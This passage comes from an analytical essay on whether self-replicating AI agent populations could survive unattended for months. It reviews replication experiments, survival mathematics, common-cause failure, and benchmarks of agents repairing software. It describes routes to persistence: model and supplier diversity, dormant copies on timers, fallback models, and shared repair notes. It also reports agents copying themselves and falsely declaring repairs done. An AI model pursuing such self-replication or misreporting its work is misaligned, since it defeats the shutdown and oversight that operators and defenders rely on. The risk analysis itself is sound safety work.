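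The worm also used security notices published in 2026, after its model's training had ended. An abandoned population's weights would become steadily more outdated, but a copy that can read and apply new information is less limited by what its model learned in training. Applying a notice about someone else's software is still easier in one respect than maintaining the copy's own software, because a failed attempt leaves the copy unchanged.

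### A week is a short time

Each of these experiments counted a copy as a success very soon after it was made. Pan et al. and Air et al. ended their measurements once a copy answered requests. Guan et al.'s main figures count the machines reached, and would still include a machine where a copy arrived on the second day and crashed on the fifth.

In the imagined month of upkeep, the chain across four countries would have ended before the server restarted on the third day, and the Toronto worm's run would have ended the day before the disk filled.

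Longer runs are necessary because unreliable software can look dependable in a short one. Suppose each copy suffers a fatal fault at random, after 60 days on average. About 89% of copies would survive a seven-day experiment, but only about 0.2% would survive a year. In a week-long run with twenty copies, about two would fail, which is too few to estimate a yearly survival rate with any precision. Other problems, such as a model's retirement or an annual renewal, come on a set date rather than at random, and a test that ends before then can't show whether the agent is ready for them.

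### Notes for the next copy

The most interesting result for upkeep comes from Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study, in which each generation of copies left notes for the next on what it had learned. The nine-billion-parameter model had to set up inference on a new device. Its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report on the study from Centrum.cz.

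Nobody retrained the model, but a generation that had struggled with an installation problem could write down what worked, and its successor could read the notes before starting. A population without an operator could adapt this way using few resources. The notes are small, any copy can carry them, and they can make up for some of a small model's lack of skill. The expectation in *Personality Self-Replicators* that agents would improve by accumulating text was a guess, but the Anthropic experiment gives it some support.

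The improvement came on only one kind of job, though. Notes about installing a model help most when the next device resembles the last one. If a software update changes the installation, old notes may mislead the copy, which would then have to work out that the notes were wrong. The notes might also preserve a mistake that happened not to matter the first time. Even at the best rate, 84%, roughly one set-up in six fails.

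Failures also waste a lot of time on slow hardware. According to Centrum.cz, the smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to set up inference. The larger one, the 26-billion-parameter model from the television-box test, took 71 to 150 hours. The 15 boxes, which cost about $55 each, had between one and four gigabytes of memory apiece, so the model could run only when split among all of them. Zhou and Freeman expect this kind of replicator to take days to double its numbers.

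They were more successful at getting a small model to cope with different machines. The nine-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware, from small hobbyist computers to data-centre chips. A population that can use whatever hardware it finds is harder to stop with a single update or patch. Zhou and Freeman emphasise this ability to deal with unfamiliar devices when they compare such a replicator with ordinary malware.

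They also estimated that a fleet as big as Kimwolf, a network of hijacked television boxes, could hold about 133,000 copies of a model. Together, the copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s, a common type of data-centre GPU. Air and colleagues put the rental price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so a company could rent the same computing power for $100 to $160 an hour. A population that size would be very hard to remove completely, but it would have less computing power than many start-ups.

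Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers regard the eight-device results as an upper bound, because the emulated devices had no protection against the agent's entry. The researchers write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance in these simplified tests by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. This forecast is about completing the copying sequence, not about how long the copies would run.

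### The work the researchers did

The clearest omission is that none of the copies had to pay for their computing. Palisade rented GPU servers, Anthropic bought television boxes and hosted GLM-5.2 elsewhere, and the Toronto group provided a whole network. An agent that had to earn the $1 to $2 an hour its server cost would have had less time for copying, and might have had to choose between paying for that server and a second one.

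The researchers also, in effect, did a good deal of repair. Pan and colleagues reset the environment before every trial, so no agent had to deal with damage from an earlier attempt. Air and colleagues saved a successful copy and started later rounds from it, so every round began with a working copy. These are normal, sensible ways to measure how often an agent can perform a task, but they remove the accumulated damage that a population in the wild would have to repair.

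Air and colleagues attribute most failures in the copying stage to transfers that timed out or prompts that grew too long for the model, and they distinguish these from limits on the model's capability. The distinction is useful for estimating what the model could do with a better scaffold. But it doesn't affect whether a copy survives, because an agent whose prompt is full still stops, and without an operator nobody will build it a better scaffold.

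The Toronto group did build a better scaffold. Guan and colleagues report that models that fit on one GPU tend to retry approaches that have already failed, forget earlier discoveries, write code with errors, and lose track of which machine they are connected to. All of these would be serious weaknesses in an agent responsible for maintenance. The group largely made up for them by splitting the work among many model calls, giving the agent an organised memory, and supplying technical guidance when it was needed. This software made a small model more capable, but it also gave the worm the results of months of human engineering from the start. To test upkeep, researchers would have to find out whether the copies could maintain that software without its developers.

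The researchers also supplied the goal. In the main tests they told the agents to replicate, and in the four-country chain each copy passed the original instructions to the next. Whether agents would replicate without being told to is disputed. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure, but also note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. For a population that somebody launched on purpose, the more practical concern is whether later copies keep pursuing the goal. In the third round, 78% of runs ended in a refusal, so a copy that works properly can still end its line by refusing to follow its instructions.

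The copies also did not have to replace losses to an opponent. Palisade's test servers had none of the usual defensive layers, and the Toronto group left out features that would have made its worm harder to detect. Air and colleagues conclude that autonomous self-replication "is no longer hypothetical", which is correct for copying under favourable conditions.

The table below compares the conditions of the four experiments in which agents made complete copies or directed others to do so. It omits *RepliBench* because its separate tasks do not form a continuous run.

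| Experiment | Run length | Who supplied the computing | Did anyone defend? | Did the agents have to pay? | Did the environment change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Up to two hours for models above 70 billion parameters | The researchers, on a physical server | No, in the main trials | No | No; the researchers reset it before each trial |
| Air and colleagues | 30 to 60 minutes per copy; 2 hours 41 minutes for the longest chain | The researchers, on GPU servers | No | No; the researchers covered the cost | Only in that each round had a new target |
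| Guan and colleagues | Seven days | The researchers, who built the network | No defenders described | No; the worm used the machines it took over | The 33 machines were fixed, but the worm could use newly published information |
| Zhou and Freeman (eight-device test) | One pass through the devices | The researchers, with GLM-5.2 on a separate server | No; the devices were open to the agent | No | No; all eight were emulated Android devices |

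## When does a population of copies last, and when does it die out?

None of the copying experiments ran for longer than a week, so nobody has yet observed a population of agents for close to a year. But we can calculate how reliably copies would have to handle faults, and how quickly they would have to replace each other, for a population to last that long. The rates below are made up for illustration unless a study is named.

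### How long one copy lasts

The rough calculation for the imagined month of upkeep works for any number of events. If a copy faces k independent events, each fatal unless handled correctly, and has probability p of handling each one correctly, its chance of surviving them all is p^k. The imagined month had four such events. A real month might also bring many smaller ones, such as an expired certificate or a half-finished software update, so this table assumes twenty.

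| Chance of handling each event (p) | Chance of surviving a month (20 events) | Chance of surviving a year (240 events) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | About 1 in 220,000 |
| 99% | 82% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 79% |

The same formula roughly describes how agents do on long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that METR's results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of the two-hour ones. Ord took this as a hint that long tasks are made up of smaller ones that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

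On his model, the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about a seventieth as long as the ones it completes half the time. To be 99% reliable at repairs that take a person ten minutes, an agent would have to complete half of all tasks that take a person twelve hours. For 99.9% reliability, it would have to complete half of those that take about 115 hours.

Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord himself concluded in 2026 that it falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues that METR's curve can't show whether the risk falls. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the hard ones pull the success rate down early and the easy ones hold it up later, so the risk seems to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao's analysis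 of them tentatively suggests that the risk rises for five frontier models, but it depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data, and the result is less clear in METR's newer data. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the risk rises over long runs and that performance sometimes collapses within sixteen self-directed steps.

If the risk rises with a copy's age, p^k overstates old copies' chances. A population could replace old copies with fresh ones, which would help if the problem is in the old copies' accumulated notes, but not if it is in the model or the scaffold. The formula also understates a copy's chances when it gets a second try, as it often does. A copy that botches 10% of its repair attempts, but always gets a second, independent attempt, fails at only 1% of repairs.

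### Replacing the copies that fail

A population can last longer than any of its members if new copies appear faster than existing ones disappear. Qu and colleagues set the condition that new copies outpace takedowns, but this doesn't count copies that stop for other reasons.

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) adapt a growth model from ecology and count losses more broadly, including agents that use up their computing budget, lose access to something they need, or get caught. They call it a toy theory and don't try to predict real numbers with it. But counting all these losses is right here, because the population has to replace a lost copy whatever the cause.

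If p is 99% and each copy faces twenty events a month, about 18 of every 100 copies fail each month. To keep the population steady, the 82 survivors have to produce 18 new copies, which is about 0.22 each, or one every four or five months. At 95%, each survivor would have to produce about 1.8 copies a month. At 99.9%, one new copy per survivor every four years would be enough.

The copying experiments suggest that 0.22 new copies a month is an easy rate to reach. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents that work alone and add one copy per success will grow in number if their success rate per attempt exceeds the share of copies lost in the time an attempt takes. A copy with an 18% chance of failing in a month has only about a 0.03% chance of failing in an hour. Air and colleagues' third-round copies succeeded in 6% of attempts lasting up to an hour, a rate about two hundred times higher, and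 still more than forty times higher with refusals counted as failures. Their test servers were easy targets, but the margin is wide enough that an agent doesn't have to be especially good at copying itself to make up for mediocre maintenance, as long as it has somewhere to put the copies and a way to pay for them.

A large enough population might last a year without replacing any lost copies. If 200 copies each have a 9% chance of surviving the year, about 18 will still be running at the end, and the chance that all 200 fail is less than one in a hundred million. The population would meet the one-year standard even though it was dying out, since only one or two copies would be left after another year.

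Crawley and Tanaka focus mainly on agents that help each other. If larger groups are better at setting up new copies, there can be a minimum size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. In one of their illustrations, a population of 16 declines but one of more than about 463 grows, even though the agents in both are equally capable. A population that depends on cooperation could therefore fail to recover from a bad month that independent agents would survive.

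### Dying out by chance

Even a population that grows on average can die out by bad luck while it is small. Suppose each copy produces a new one at an average rate of b a day and fails at an average rate of d a day, with b larger than d. The chance that a population starting with n copies eventually dies out is (d/b)^n.

This is a textbook result about birth-death processes. The closely related branching process goes back to Francis Galton's nineteenth-century work on why family names die out. To derive the formula, let q be the chance that one copy's whole line dies out. The copy fails before it replicates with probability d/(b + d), which ends the line. Otherwise there are two copies, and both their lines have to die out, which has probability q². So q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]q², which has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. The smaller one is correct, because the chance that the line has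 died out by a given generation starts at zero and rises towards the first solution it meets. With n copies, n separate lines all have to die out, so the probability is (d/b)ⁿ when d is less than b.

If b = 0.06 and d = 0.05, a copy lasts 20 days on average and makes a new one about every 17 days. A population that starts with one copy then has an 83% chance of dying out. The chance falls to 16% with ten copies, about 1% with 25, and practically zero with 100. Nearly all the risk comes early. A population that starts with ten copies has a 15% chance of dying out in the first year and about a 1% chance of dying out after that.

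A small group can die out even if its numbers hold level on average. If b and d are both 0.05, ten copies have a 59% chance of dying out within a year, while 100 copies have about a 0.5% chance.

The formula also assumes that the population can grow without limit. If a shortage of machines or money caps its size, the population will eventually die out, but how long that takes depends heavily on the cap. At the original rates, a population that starts with ten copies and can never exceed ten lasts about eleven months on average. If the cap is 100 instead, the average is more than a million years.

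### When the copies fail together

The million-year figure is unrealistic because it depends on copies failing independently. Suppose there is also a 10% chance each month of a shared failure that stops every copy and that none of them can repair. The chance of avoiding it for twelve months is 0.9 to the power 12, or 28%, no matter how many copies there are.

| Copies at the start (b = 0.06, d = 0.05 a day) | Chance of lasting a year, independent failures only | Chance of lasting a year, with a 10% monthly shared failure as well |
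|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 85% | 24% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 28% |

Engineers call this problem common-cause failure and have dealt with it for decades. A power station's backup pumps are little use if one flood ruins them all. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that a shared cause can defeat the purpose of having spares. They credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on the problem, starting with an American reactor safety study in 1975.

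The beta-factor model, the simplest method engineers use, splits a component's failures into those that affect it alone and a share, called beta, that affect the whole group at once. For example, a large population that replaces its ordinary losses might consist of copies that are 99% reliable, each with a 9% chance of lasting a year. If a tenth of the copies' failures are shared, the population has a 79% chance of lasting the year. If half are shared, the chance is 30%, and if all are shared, it is 9%, the same as for a single copy. The individual copies are equally reliable in all three cases, so we can't predict how long a population would last from a test that measures only how long one agent runs.

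A shared weakness can wipe out a whole population only if something exposes it in every copy at the same time. Copies run out of disk space on different days, so even if they all fail at the repair in the same way, the population loses them one at a time and can replace them in between. But when a company retires a model, every copy that calls it stops at the same time.

There is good evidence that copies of one model would have the same weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined cases in which METR ran the same AI several times on the same task, with no run influencing another. In 83% of these cases, the runs all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if the outcomes had depended only on the AI, the length of the task and luck. An AI can do some tasks but not others of the same length, and running it again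 seldom changes which ones it can do.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between answers from the same model, where 1 means that the answers are always right or wrong together. Under a standard formula, N voters with a correlation of r are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent voters. Even at a correlation of 0.53, 200 copies of one model are worth fewer than two independent voters.

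Copies may not be able to avoid this by rewriting their own instructions, as the agents in *Personality Self-Replicators* do. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems, and found that changing the prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. When groups of three or five programs voted on each answer, voting produced only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and about a quarter when one model had written all the programs. The failures also overlapped more on edge cases, the unusual inputs at the limits of a problem. This is a bad sign for upkeep, because the changes that threaten a whole population are likely to be unusual ones. Human programmers have a milder form of this problem. In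 a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, which the paper cites, programs that people had written separately often failed on the same inputs.

Running several different models helps, but less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

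But a population can recover without a majority being right, if one group of copies gets the repair right and replaces the others. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one model had the correct answer, which is much more encouraging for a mixed population than the result of the vote. Even in a very mixed group, though, all the models can fail on the same problems. All 67 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) failed the same 5.2% of maths problems, about twice the number predicted by a statistical model that already allowed for correlation. That is only 17 problems out of 330, so the true rate is uncertain, and neither test resembles repairing a server.

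It isn't clear whether better models will make this easier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more with each other when they were wrong, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies used different tasks, and nobody has tested which pattern holds for maintenance. Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will fail differently, because the companies train on overlapping data and sometimes build on the same earlier models, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out.

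For many shared failures, the choice of model would make no difference. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes a simulation in which three AI reviewers relied on the same faulty evidence and decisions needed a two-thirds vote. The reviewers approved unsafe decisions 97.3% of the time. Giving them different models reduced this only to 96.8%, but giving them separate sources of evidence reduced it to 6.7%. The researchers programmed the fault themselves, so the figures only illustrate the reasoning, but the same reasoning applies to suppliers. An agent that calls two models through one account with one company loses access to both if the company closes the account.

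### Variety, dormant copies and inherited repairs

A population could split itself into two groups with different models, scaffolds and suppliers, so that each has its own 10% monthly chance of a fatal shared failure. If the groups don't restore each other, the chance that at least one lasts the year rises from 28% to 49%. If the surviving group can restore the other within a month, the population ends only if both fail in the same month, and its chance of lasting the year rises to 89%. The groups would probably not be fully independent, but even if a fifth of each group's shared failures hit both at once, the population would have a 73% chance of lasting the year.

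So partial variety helps a lot, provided each group can rebuild the other. Air and colleagues had Claude set up working copies of Qwen, which showed that an agent running on one model can install another. But the population would have to maintain two sets of software and pay two sets of suppliers, and a weak group might not be able to restore a strong one. Copies that all descend from one successful ancestor would also tend to lose any variety they began with, because the fastest-spreading version crowds out the rest.

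A dormant copy that starts itself on a timer could also revive the population after a temporary disaster, such as a long outage or a wave of removals. If half of the shared failures were temporary and dormant copies always revived the population afterward, the chance of lasting the year would rise from 28% to 54%. Dormant copies would not help against a permanent change, such as the retirement of their model. A copy that started after that would have the same problem as the copies that died, and its software would be even more out of date. Storing a copy costs less than running inference, but someone still has to keep the machine switched on and the account open.

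Inherited repairs would reduce ordinary losses. Once one copy has worked out how to fix a fault, it can pass the solution on, as the generations in Zhou and Freeman's experiment did with their notes. If this raised reliability from 99% to 99.9%, monthly losses would fall from 18% to 2%. The danger from a faulty repair depends on how it spreads. If a copy passed it only to its own descendants, it would endanger only that branch. Sending every repair to the whole population at once can save copies that haven't met the fault yet, but a faulty one could make them all fail together. At a 1% monthly chance of a bad update that nobody can undo, the population has an 11% chance of destroying itself within a year. Software companies reduce this risk by trying an update on a few machines first, and agents could do the same if they could tell that the update had gone wrong.

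Keeping copies working is harder than the population arithmetic suggests, because the arithmetic treats every copy as either working or gone. A copy with corrupted notes might run for months, paying its bills but doing nothing useful. It would still count as a survivor, and if it could replicate, it would pass the corruption on to new copies.

The arithmetic also uses the same loss rate at every population size. Crawley and Tanaka make this assumption too, but suggest that a fuller model could let the loss rate rise as a population grows and becomes easier to detect. Growth would then protect the population from bad luck but expose it to more removals. If its copies also depend on each other's help, the population could have a minimum size below which it can't recover, as well as a maximum size above which it is too easily detected to keep growing, and it would have to stay between the two.

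## Can agents keep their own software working for months?

The survival formula depends on how reliably a copy handles each fault, and the 95%, 99% and 99.9% used so far were only illustrations. Benchmarks from 2026 provide some real figures for how well agents repair live services and repeatedly change one piece of software. A copy would need both skills to maintain itself. None of these tests lasted for months, so applying their results to long-term upkeep takes some interpretation.

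### What goes wrong inside a copy

Unattended software breaks in fairly predictable ways. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on Ghosh and colleagues' 2022 study of incidents at a large cloud service. Bugs in code caused 27.0% of the incidents, and faulty dependencies (other software that a program relies on) caused 16.4%. Infrastructure accounted for 15.8%, deployment for 13.2%, configuration bugs for 12.5%, databases and networks for 10.5%, and authentication problems, such as a login that stops working, for 4.6%.

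An agent on one rented server has much less software than a cloud company, so it should have far fewer incidents, and the mix would differ. Code bugs, configuration bugs and deployment problems make up just over half of the cloud incidents, and most appear when somebody changes something. An agent that left its own software alone would avoid many of these problems until a change elsewhere forced it to update.

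| Fault | Does the copy keep running? | Does it get a warning? | What could repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disk | Usually, but it can't save its notes | Yes, if the scaffold passes on the error | The copy itself |
| Expired credential for a tool | Yes, without that tool | Yes | The copy itself, if the account is still open |
| Expired credential for the model | No | Only the scaffold receives the error | A fallback in the scaffold, or another copy |
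| Broken dependency | Often only until the next restart | Sometimes | The copy before the restart, another copy afterwards |
| Corrupted memory | Yes, but it acts on false information | Usually not | A copy with good notes, if something reveals the problem |
| Bad update on every copy | Depends on the update | Depends on the update | An automatic return to the old version, or a copy without the update |

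### When the agent itself is down

When the model was retired in the imagined month, the copies also lost their means of repair. A scaffold that won't start has the same effect, no matter how good the agent is at repairs. The benchmarks leave this problem out. For example, *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) put each agent in its own working environment next to the broken system, and the fault did not affect the agent's connection to its model.

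Ordinary software with no intelligence can sometimes get a copy of an agent running again. A short program can restart the scaffold after a crash or go back to the previous version if a new one won't start. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that a loop that only restarted programs could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in an older benchmark, ITBench. They consider this a flaw in the benchmark, because restarting cleared the alert without removing the fault. But a copy that only had to stay up could keep running with such a fault for quite a while.

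Another copy can also help if it notices that the first has stopped, doesn't have the same fault, and has either access to the first copy's server or enough money to rent a new one. The most dangerous case is therefore a bad update that every running copy has installed. Any copy can undo an update that only disables one tool, but if the update stops the scaffold from starting, the population depends on a rollback program that still works or a dormant copy that never installed the update.

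### Repairing live services

Companies employ site reliability engineers to keep online services running, and several benchmarks test agents at that job. AIOpsLab and ITBench, both from 2025, run an application, break something in it, and test whether the agent can find and fix the fault. AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench if the alert has cleared. Good agents now do well on these problems. An agent called Stratus, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fixed the fault in 83% of its attempts at 34 problems that Clark and colleagues took from the two benchmarks for their set of 90.

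They also added 13 problems involving kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lacked. The share of attempts in which Stratus both identified the cause and fixed the fault fell from 64% on the older problems to 18% on these. The share also fell for two coding agents, from 61% to 28% for Claude Code and from 58% to 15% for Codex. In one new problem, which simulated a failing disk, the agents blamed the application and never proposed checking the disk.

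After a wrong diagnosis, agents still fixed the fault in 22% to 62% of cases, partly because they saw that the failure was continuing and tried something else. Trying again in this way could help a copy that has plenty of time and a clear sign that something is wrong.

*Incident-Arena* is a more demanding test because Fu and colleagues checked whether the repairs lasted. They built 20 tasks around two real business applications and an imitation of the messaging service Slack. Agents had an hour to make each repair. The researchers then measured the service under fresh traffic, and restarted the affected part or repeated whatever had triggered the fault. Ten models made 3,000 attempts in total, and GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 64.3% of the time in its strongest configuration. Its average over all settings was 59%, compared with 31% for the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

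In 782 of the 1,948 failures, the agent's change was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. In 756, including some of the same failures, the agent reported that it was done while the service was still performing badly. The first kind of failure resembles the faulty start-up script in the imagined month.

Some agents also seem to have spoiled correct repairs. Agents that carried out every step of the reference solution and then left the system alone passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept changing things. The comparison doesn't prove that the extra changes caused the failures, but in some cases the researchers saw an agent fix a setting and then move it out of range again. More reasoning barely helped the eight models with five levels of reasoning effort, which had a pass rate of 39% at the lowest level and 44% at the highest.

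These pass rates are far below the 99% that a copy would need, but a copy's own server would be much easier to repair, because the imitation of Slack had 47 separately running components and its designers aimed the tasks at weaknesses of frontier models. Agents are much more reliable with simple faults that come with a clear warning. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), agents had to notice that a service was overloaded and add capacity. Of 13 model configurations, 11 succeeded in at least nine of ten trials, and those models are now old. People still seem to be well ahead on hard repairs, at least with databases. Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which human administrators made safe repairs in 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

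Faults can also overlap. Tian and colleagues introduced about 60 faults into a live application during a 90-minute run, so about six were active at a time, and called the agent every two minutes. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, with most of its points coming from grouping alerts and finding causes. The method that repaired the most faults before the researchers removed them was a fixed set of rules with no language model, and it repaired only 2.4%. As faults accumulated, agents filed many more incident reports but took only slightly more action. One method, running on the model Kimi K2.5, left users with 50% more disruption than doing nothing would have.

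Tian and colleagues used fairly cheap models, removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and deliberately overloaded the agents. Their results are therefore poor evidence about an ordinary week of upkeep, when a copy might have hours to fix a single problem. They are more relevant to a day when one outside change breaks several things at once. With only five faults per run, one agent handled 17% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full runs.

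### Mistakes that stay in the software

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task, on code that people wrote, and grade it once. In newer ones, such as *SWE-CI* (2026), the agent's changes stay in place and it has to build on them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) did this with 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agent received each request in a new conversation and worked on the code as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests checked every step, but the agent never learned the results.

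On average, ten models completed 95% of requests that they took one at a time. But only 51% of their chains ended with everything working, and only 39% ran without anything failing or breaking along the way. The 39% is close to the 36% that the survival formula gave for twenty events at 95% reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 67% of its chains and getting through 56% without any failure.

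Cuadron and Gupta found that agents had trouble building on their own code when it contained mistakes the agents hadn't noticed. Agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed something, and the next request then failed about twice as often. Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed ever passed again. When the researchers confirmed that all the earlier requests had succeeded, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on code that people had written.

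Earlier failures made later ones more likely. Claude Opus 5 succeeded at 96% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, but at 61% when three or more were. Part of this drop occurred because hard requests tend to come together. But agents also failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often after an unnoticed mistake than when given the same requests on the developers' working code.

Starting each step with a fresh prompt, Newport's remedy for cluttered prompts, would not prevent this kind of decline. The agents in the *BOBA* tests already had a fresh prompt for every request, and the errors were in the files.

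Agents completed 59% of chains instead of 51% when Cuadron and Gupta told them about each failed request and gave them one chance to repair it. Starting afresh without being told of the failure made no difference. A second agent could not reliably report these failures, because models that reviewed finished code judged it correctly only 53% of the time.

A rogue copy would have nobody to run hidden tests, but it would still learn of some faults when programs crash, services reject requests, or clients refuse to pay for bad work. These would include the faults that most directly threaten its survival. Other faults produce no signal until it is too late, such as a backup that stopped saving anything two months ago.

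### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work an agent can do by itself. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an agent completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also calculates a shorter horizon at 80% success. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, as in Ord's model, a 16-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about five hours at 80%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that the 80% horizon has been doubling about every four months.

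If a person would need ten minutes to deal with each of the 48 incidents in a year of the imagined upkeep, the year would contain eight hours of repair work. In Ord's model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would get through all of it only 71% of the time.

But METR measures single tasks. Somebody gives the agent a task and a working environment, and the test ends when the agent finishes. During a year of upkeep, the copy has to notice for itself that there is a task. The eight hours of work are spread over months in which its notes, its software and the services it uses all change, and the copy has to deal with the results of its earlier repairs. The *BOBA* results show that success on single tasks can be misleading, since a model that completed 95% of them separately could still fail half of the chains.

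The horizon also measures how long a task takes a human, not how long the agent runs. An agent may finish a 16-hour task much faster, so success is little evidence of how well it would work after running for 16 days. A success rate of 50% or even 80% is also far too low for repairing a fault that would otherwise end the copy. For upkeep, a more useful measure would be the task length at which an agent fails 1% of the time, but that is much harder to determine because it takes hundreds of attempts to see a few failures.

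### Agents that change their own software

A copy must eventually change its software. Qu and colleagues propose a cycle in which the agent makes changes, tests them, and tracks its profits, failure rate and number of bans. Testing is the weak step, because agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of an unnoticed mistake in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. Tracking profits and bans is a better check because the agent doesn't write the results itself, but it is slow and noisy. If income falls in June, the cause might be any of the changes since April, or something outside the agent.

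Cuadron and Gupta also found that agents broke something that had worked in 23% to 43% of attempts at a chain, depending on the model. Usually it was the agent's own earlier work. If every change carries the same risk, that is roughly 1% to 3% per change. An agent that edited its scaffold once a week would then have a 49% to 77% chance of breaking something within a year.

The real risk could be lower, because the requests averaged about 400 lines of code, while an agent might need to edit only one line to keep up with a changed service. Most breakages would also not be fatal. But repairs can break things too. When agents tried to fix a failed request after the outside message, the share of chains in which something broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

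There is less evidence about agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that most of them are evaluated on benchmarks designed to measure coding ability. A higher score on these benchmarks doesn't show that a change the agent kept made it better, since the agent may just have had more practice on the same test. The notes that helped later generations in Zhou and Freeman's experiment are a promising but narrow exception.

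### Changes from outside

Even if nothing in a copy's own software broke, it would still need repairs because the services it uses change. The difficulty of a repair depends more on whether the change produces an error than on how large the change is. If a payment service renames a field in its API, the copy's next request fails, and the error message may name the missing field. If the service instead switches from reporting amounts in dollars to reporting them in cents, every request succeeds, but the copy's accounts are wrong by a factor of a hundred.

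Programming skill doesn't help with new account rules. If a hosting company starts to require a passport, the copy has to find another host or a person willing to help. Installing a security patch can break the scaffold, but skipping it leaves the server open to other attackers. If the copy got onto someone else's server through a security flaw, the owner may patch the flaw and remove the copy.

A model's knowledge also goes out of date, because it stops at the end of training. If a programming library has changed in the two years since then, an agent using the model will tend to write code for the old version. This is a minor problem if the code fails with a clear error message, since the agent can look up the new version. It is worse when the agent doesn't realise it needs to look anything up. An API-dependent replicator can avoid most of this by switching to newer models as companies release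 them. A weight-carrying replicator has to download a new model, and may not have hardware that can run it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Agents that depend on a company's model can lose access to it suddenly, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable publicly available model, on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government was worried about a method for getting around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, not about rogue agents.

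The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July, when access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was still being restored.

If 200 copies of a rogue agent had all switched to Fable 5 in the days after its launch, with no backup model set up, every copy would have stopped working on the evening of 12 June. Buying Fable 5 through another cloud company would not have helped, because Anthropic had disabled the model itself. The servers would have kept running until their bills came due, but no copy could have earned money to pay them. Copies with paid-up servers and a scaffold that kept retrying would have started working again in July, but others would have lost their servers by then. A population can survive a temporary shared failure like this if some of its copies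 can stay dormant at low cost.

Anthropic left its other models running during the suspension, so a scaffold that switched to Claude Opus 4.8 after a few failed calls would have lost very little time, though its copies would have been somewhat less capable for three weeks. Setting up such a fallback takes a few lines of code, and ordinary businesses do it too. The suspension, which covered only two models, would therefore have removed only the populations that had no fallback. Surviving an order that covered a whole company would require a second supplier, and surviving one that covered every American company would require a foreign or open-weight model.

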